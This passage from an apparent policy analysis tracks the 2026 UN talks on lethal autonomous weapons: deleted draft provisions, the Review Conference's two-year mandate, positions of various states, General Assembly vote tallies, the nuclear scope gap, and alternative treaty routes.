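| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Dropped |
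| Deactivation | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | No reported change |
| Legal reviews | For new weapons and for significant modifications | Reviews kept, but not the clause on modifications |
| Accountability | Stays with people, and states must investigate possible violations | Principle kept, duty to investigate simplified |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) and *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* are automatic transcripts of these meetings, so their wording is approximate. The main losses are still the same in both.

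According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, before the group adopted the characterisation, in den Bosch recorded delegations' understanding that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore probably fall under it, even though the American directive could class the drone as semi-autonomous when an operator takes the final decision.

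The new sentence distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. In den Bosch's example of a specific group was a particular formation that the attack's planners had identified. A system that picks objects from a general category still counts as autonomous. This is very close to the American distinction between a specific target group and a type of target, and it has the same difficulty, because in den Bosch did not explain what happens if the formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

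He removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Brazil also complained that the final report failed to recognise the ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate or limit. That ban was probably the draft's most useful prohibition for payloads such as gas and fire, which spread after release. Omitting it changes no state's legal obligations, because the general rule against indiscriminate attacks still applies, but governments now lack an agreed statement of how that rule limits autonomous weapons.

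Negotiators also deleted two other provisions that affect payloads. The first, in the December draft, called for a review of any modification that significantly affected a weapon's "anticipated effects". It would have covered an army unit that replaced explosives with thermite on an approved drone. Ireland and France both noted that a provision on reviewing modified weapons was missing. The second limited a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and was the clause most likely to stop software from switching between weapons on board. Türkiye was still commenting on a clause about mission parameters before the final session, so negotiators probably deleted this provision in the last hours.

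Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba regretted that the final text dropped language on predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil said that every earlier version had included it, but the December draft did not. Later drafts by In den Bosch included the terms, and in August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described them as essential. On this point the final text is weaker than the summer drafts but no weaker than the December draft.

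The wording on the human role now leaves more room for interpretation. Italy explained that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a commander who sets the limits before launch could satisfy the requirement without being able to stop the attack. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Norway said the report lists only some of the measures needed to keep control, and Panama said practical guidance was missing.

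Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, "with important paragraphs deleted". It said a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations, as did Brazil and Ireland. German diplomats called the text an excellent result given how far apart the governments had been.

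### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how to continue. Fifty states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, nearly as many as the group had held in three years, to produce a draft protocol. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further and wanted negotiators to finish a binding treaty within a year, Bot Mutiny reports.

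Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished at about 4:45 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

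Countries agreed that the group would spend two years elaborating an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

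Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The change of verb is probably its least serious weakness. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee could vote on disputed points, whereas the CCW group must decide by consensus.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one in 2026. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had warned a year earlier that negotiations might not begin until after 2026. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention, at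 a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to have large advantages that could reduce harm in war, and it wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. All sides accept that IHL applies, but they disagree about what it requires when the person launching a weapon does not know what it will attack.

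At the preparatory meeting, the US delegation said the group had not had time to settle several issues, including how IHL rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. It proposed a multi-year mandate with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice, because the technology and state practice are changing rapidly. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely favours leaving the controls to individual states.

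India asked for enough time to deliberate in a structured way. It does not want rules that impede legitimate research or stigmatise technologies with peaceful uses, and it points out that states face different security conditions. China supports developing rules within the convention and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. In its short statement to the preparatory meeting, China gave no further reasons and did not say whether the rules should be binding.

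Austria argues for a treaty mainly because many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. New Zealand wants common obligations and standards, and Norway would combine bans and regulations with practical guidelines. These countries and other supporters of a treaty also argue that after more than ten years, another round of discussion will not resolve the remaining disputes. The American list of open questions partly supports their case, because a voluntary exchange of practice would not require any government to give up its own interpretation of the law.

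A binding text might still do little more than repeat IHL. The ICRC therefore wants two additional rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could be used in any realistic combat situation without a significant risk of illegal attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

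The ICRC's proposed ban depends on what triggers a weapon, regardless of what it fires, so it would also cover an autonomous laser that searches for soldiers. A heat beam aimed at a crowd would be a harder case, because the December draft's characterisation includes weapons that cause injury, and a government might argue that brief pain is not an injury. The ban would not prohibit a weapon that attacks tanks, even though it kills the crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

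The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to stop being a lawful target. The rule would prevent this common kind of error, but the payload could still harm people near a correctly identified target.

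Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay puts civilians at risk because autonomous weapons are already reaching the battlefield. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, in an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, raised the hardest objection to a quick treaty, arguing that it would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Supporters can answer that waiting for those states may mean waiting indefinitely. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Together, these tendencies hinder the mutual concessions that decision-making by consensus normally encourages. Governments did make concessions on wording in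 the September text, but only after agreeing that the text would not decide whether anything was binding.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where opponents of new rules have been a small minority. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly then makes the final decision. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

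| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Committee text | 163 in favour | Must confirm the committee's text |

The 163 votes in October 2026 were cast in committee, so they are best compared with earlier committee votes. Committee support was slightly higher than in 2025 and about the same as in 2023. Plenary totals can be higher or lower than committee totals, partly because different delegations are absent.

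The UN General Assembly's requests have become more ambitious. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their text "with a view to future negotiations". According to the ICRC, the 2026 text calls for the negotiation of an instrument.

Russia voted against all three plenary resolutions from 2023 to 2025. India opposed the first, and the United States supported the first two before voting against the third. The resolutions are not binding, and many of the governments that vote for them have no autonomous weapons to give up. The votes are therefore better evidence of how many states would attend treaty negotiations than of how many major military powers would accept the resulting treaty.

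### Payloads the talks may not reach

A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons might not apply to a drone that carries a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. The convention does not define "conventional", but its Article 8 provides for new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons", and the UN has treated these unconventional weapons as a separate category since 1948. The December draft opened with a bracketed phrase that confined the characterisation to the CCW's scope, and in den Bosch later described the adopted characterisation as "within the framework of the CCW".

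The gap hardly matters for chemical and biological weapons. States that have joined the conventions on those weapons cannot legally use them at all, so a rule on how much human control they need would add nothing. It might even suggest that an autonomous chemical weapon could be acceptable with enough human control.

Lasers, microwaves, acoustic devices, incendiaries and explosive swarms count as conventional weapons under the CCW, which already regulates two of these classes. A protocol on autonomy could cover them all. Zachary Kallenborn's proposal to classify large armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction might inadvertently let a government argue that such swarms lie outside the CCW.

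The gap affects radiological weapons, which no treaty specifically bans, and is most serious for nuclear weapons, which no treaty bans for the five recognised nuclear powers. A CCW protocol might require human control over a conventionally armed torpedo that searches for an aircraft carrier, but leave the same torpedo unregulated if it carried a nuclear warhead.

Part of the GGE's draft is broader, recognising that IHL governs "the use of all weapons" and that custom, humanity and public conscience still protect people where no agreement applies. Those principles would cover a nuclear torpedo, but they do not specify who must select its target. Extending the protocol would be difficult because every nuclear-armed state except North Korea is a party to the CCW and could block the change.

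There is a good case for dealing with nuclear weapons in separate talks. Only nine governments have them, and the main danger is false warnings and launch orders, which have little to do with how a drone recognises a tank. Officials would have to discuss secret command systems that they would never describe to 128 delegations. Adding nuclear weapons to the CCW talks would also give opponents of a protocol another reason to reject it.

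No such talks exist, which makes this answer less convincing. The nuclear-armed states have made a few pledges about human control, but none voted for the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United States included a similar pledge in its February 2023 declaration on military AI, then removed it from the version that other states endorsed that November. Separate talks might also focus on the decision to launch and overlook a vehicle that chooses its target afterwards.

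Governments could reduce the problem without extending the protocol by adding a clause stating that the protocol does not authorise any autonomous weapon outside its scope. Nobody could then treat the omission of nuclear weapons as permission. Nuclear-armed states might accept this clause more readily than a rule that limits their forces, but it would not stop them from building an autonomous nuclear weapon.

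### Where else governments could negotiate

Governments that want a treaty have several alternatives to a CCW protocol, each with its own drawbacks.

| Route | Who takes part | Likely speed | Effect on major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India | 2028 or later | Strong if they join, but each can block or weaken the text |
| General Assembly treaty | Any UN member | Months to several years after the Assembly votes to negotiate | They cannot block it but can refuse to join |
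| Treaty among willing states | Governments that accept its aim | One to two years for landmines and cluster munitions | Mostly indirect, through allies, suppliers and public opinion |
| Political declaration | Any state that endorses it | Months | They are more willing to join, but nothing binds them |

The General Assembly has adopted treaties over the objections of powerful states. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later, almost seven years after work on it began. Negotiators finished the treaty banning nuclear weapons in under four months in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state joined. A General Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons could formally close the scope gap by covering every payload, but the nuclear-armed states would probably stay out again.

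The landmine treaty shows what willing states can achieve and the limits of their influence. They wrote it in less than a year, and most countries have joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India have not. American policy moved closer to the treaty for long periods, but in 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 five of the treaty's parties near Russia, including Poland and Finland, began to leave. This suggests that even a ban that influences governments in peacetime may lose support when they expect to be attacked.

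Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than mines because a mine is easy to recognise, while an outsider may be unable to tell whether a drone attacked with an operator's approval. A treaty among willing states could still affect makers of sensors or targeting software in those states, and could complicate joint operations with an ally that used prohibited weapons.

A political declaration avoids most of these disputes because it creates no legal duties. More than 50 states have endorsed the American declaration on military AI, but Russia and China have not. Declarations can spread good practice in testing and training. They are easy to update, but that also makes it easy for a government to drop an inconvenient commitment, as the 2023 change to the American text shows.

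Many governments are reluctant to move the talks out of the CCW. Russia told the preparatory meeting that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive, and India objected to parallel sets of rules. Even South Africa, which wants a clear mandate to negotiate, warned that moving to other forums could deepen divisions. Brazil still considers the CCW the best route but said the goal could not be postponed indefinitely.

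Panama suggested using Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Supporters claim such a majority, so they could probably force negotiations to begin. But the article requires the conference to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the convention itself, by consensus. Russia or the United States could therefore block the final text, and supporters would again have to choose between a weaker protocol and a treaty outside the convention.
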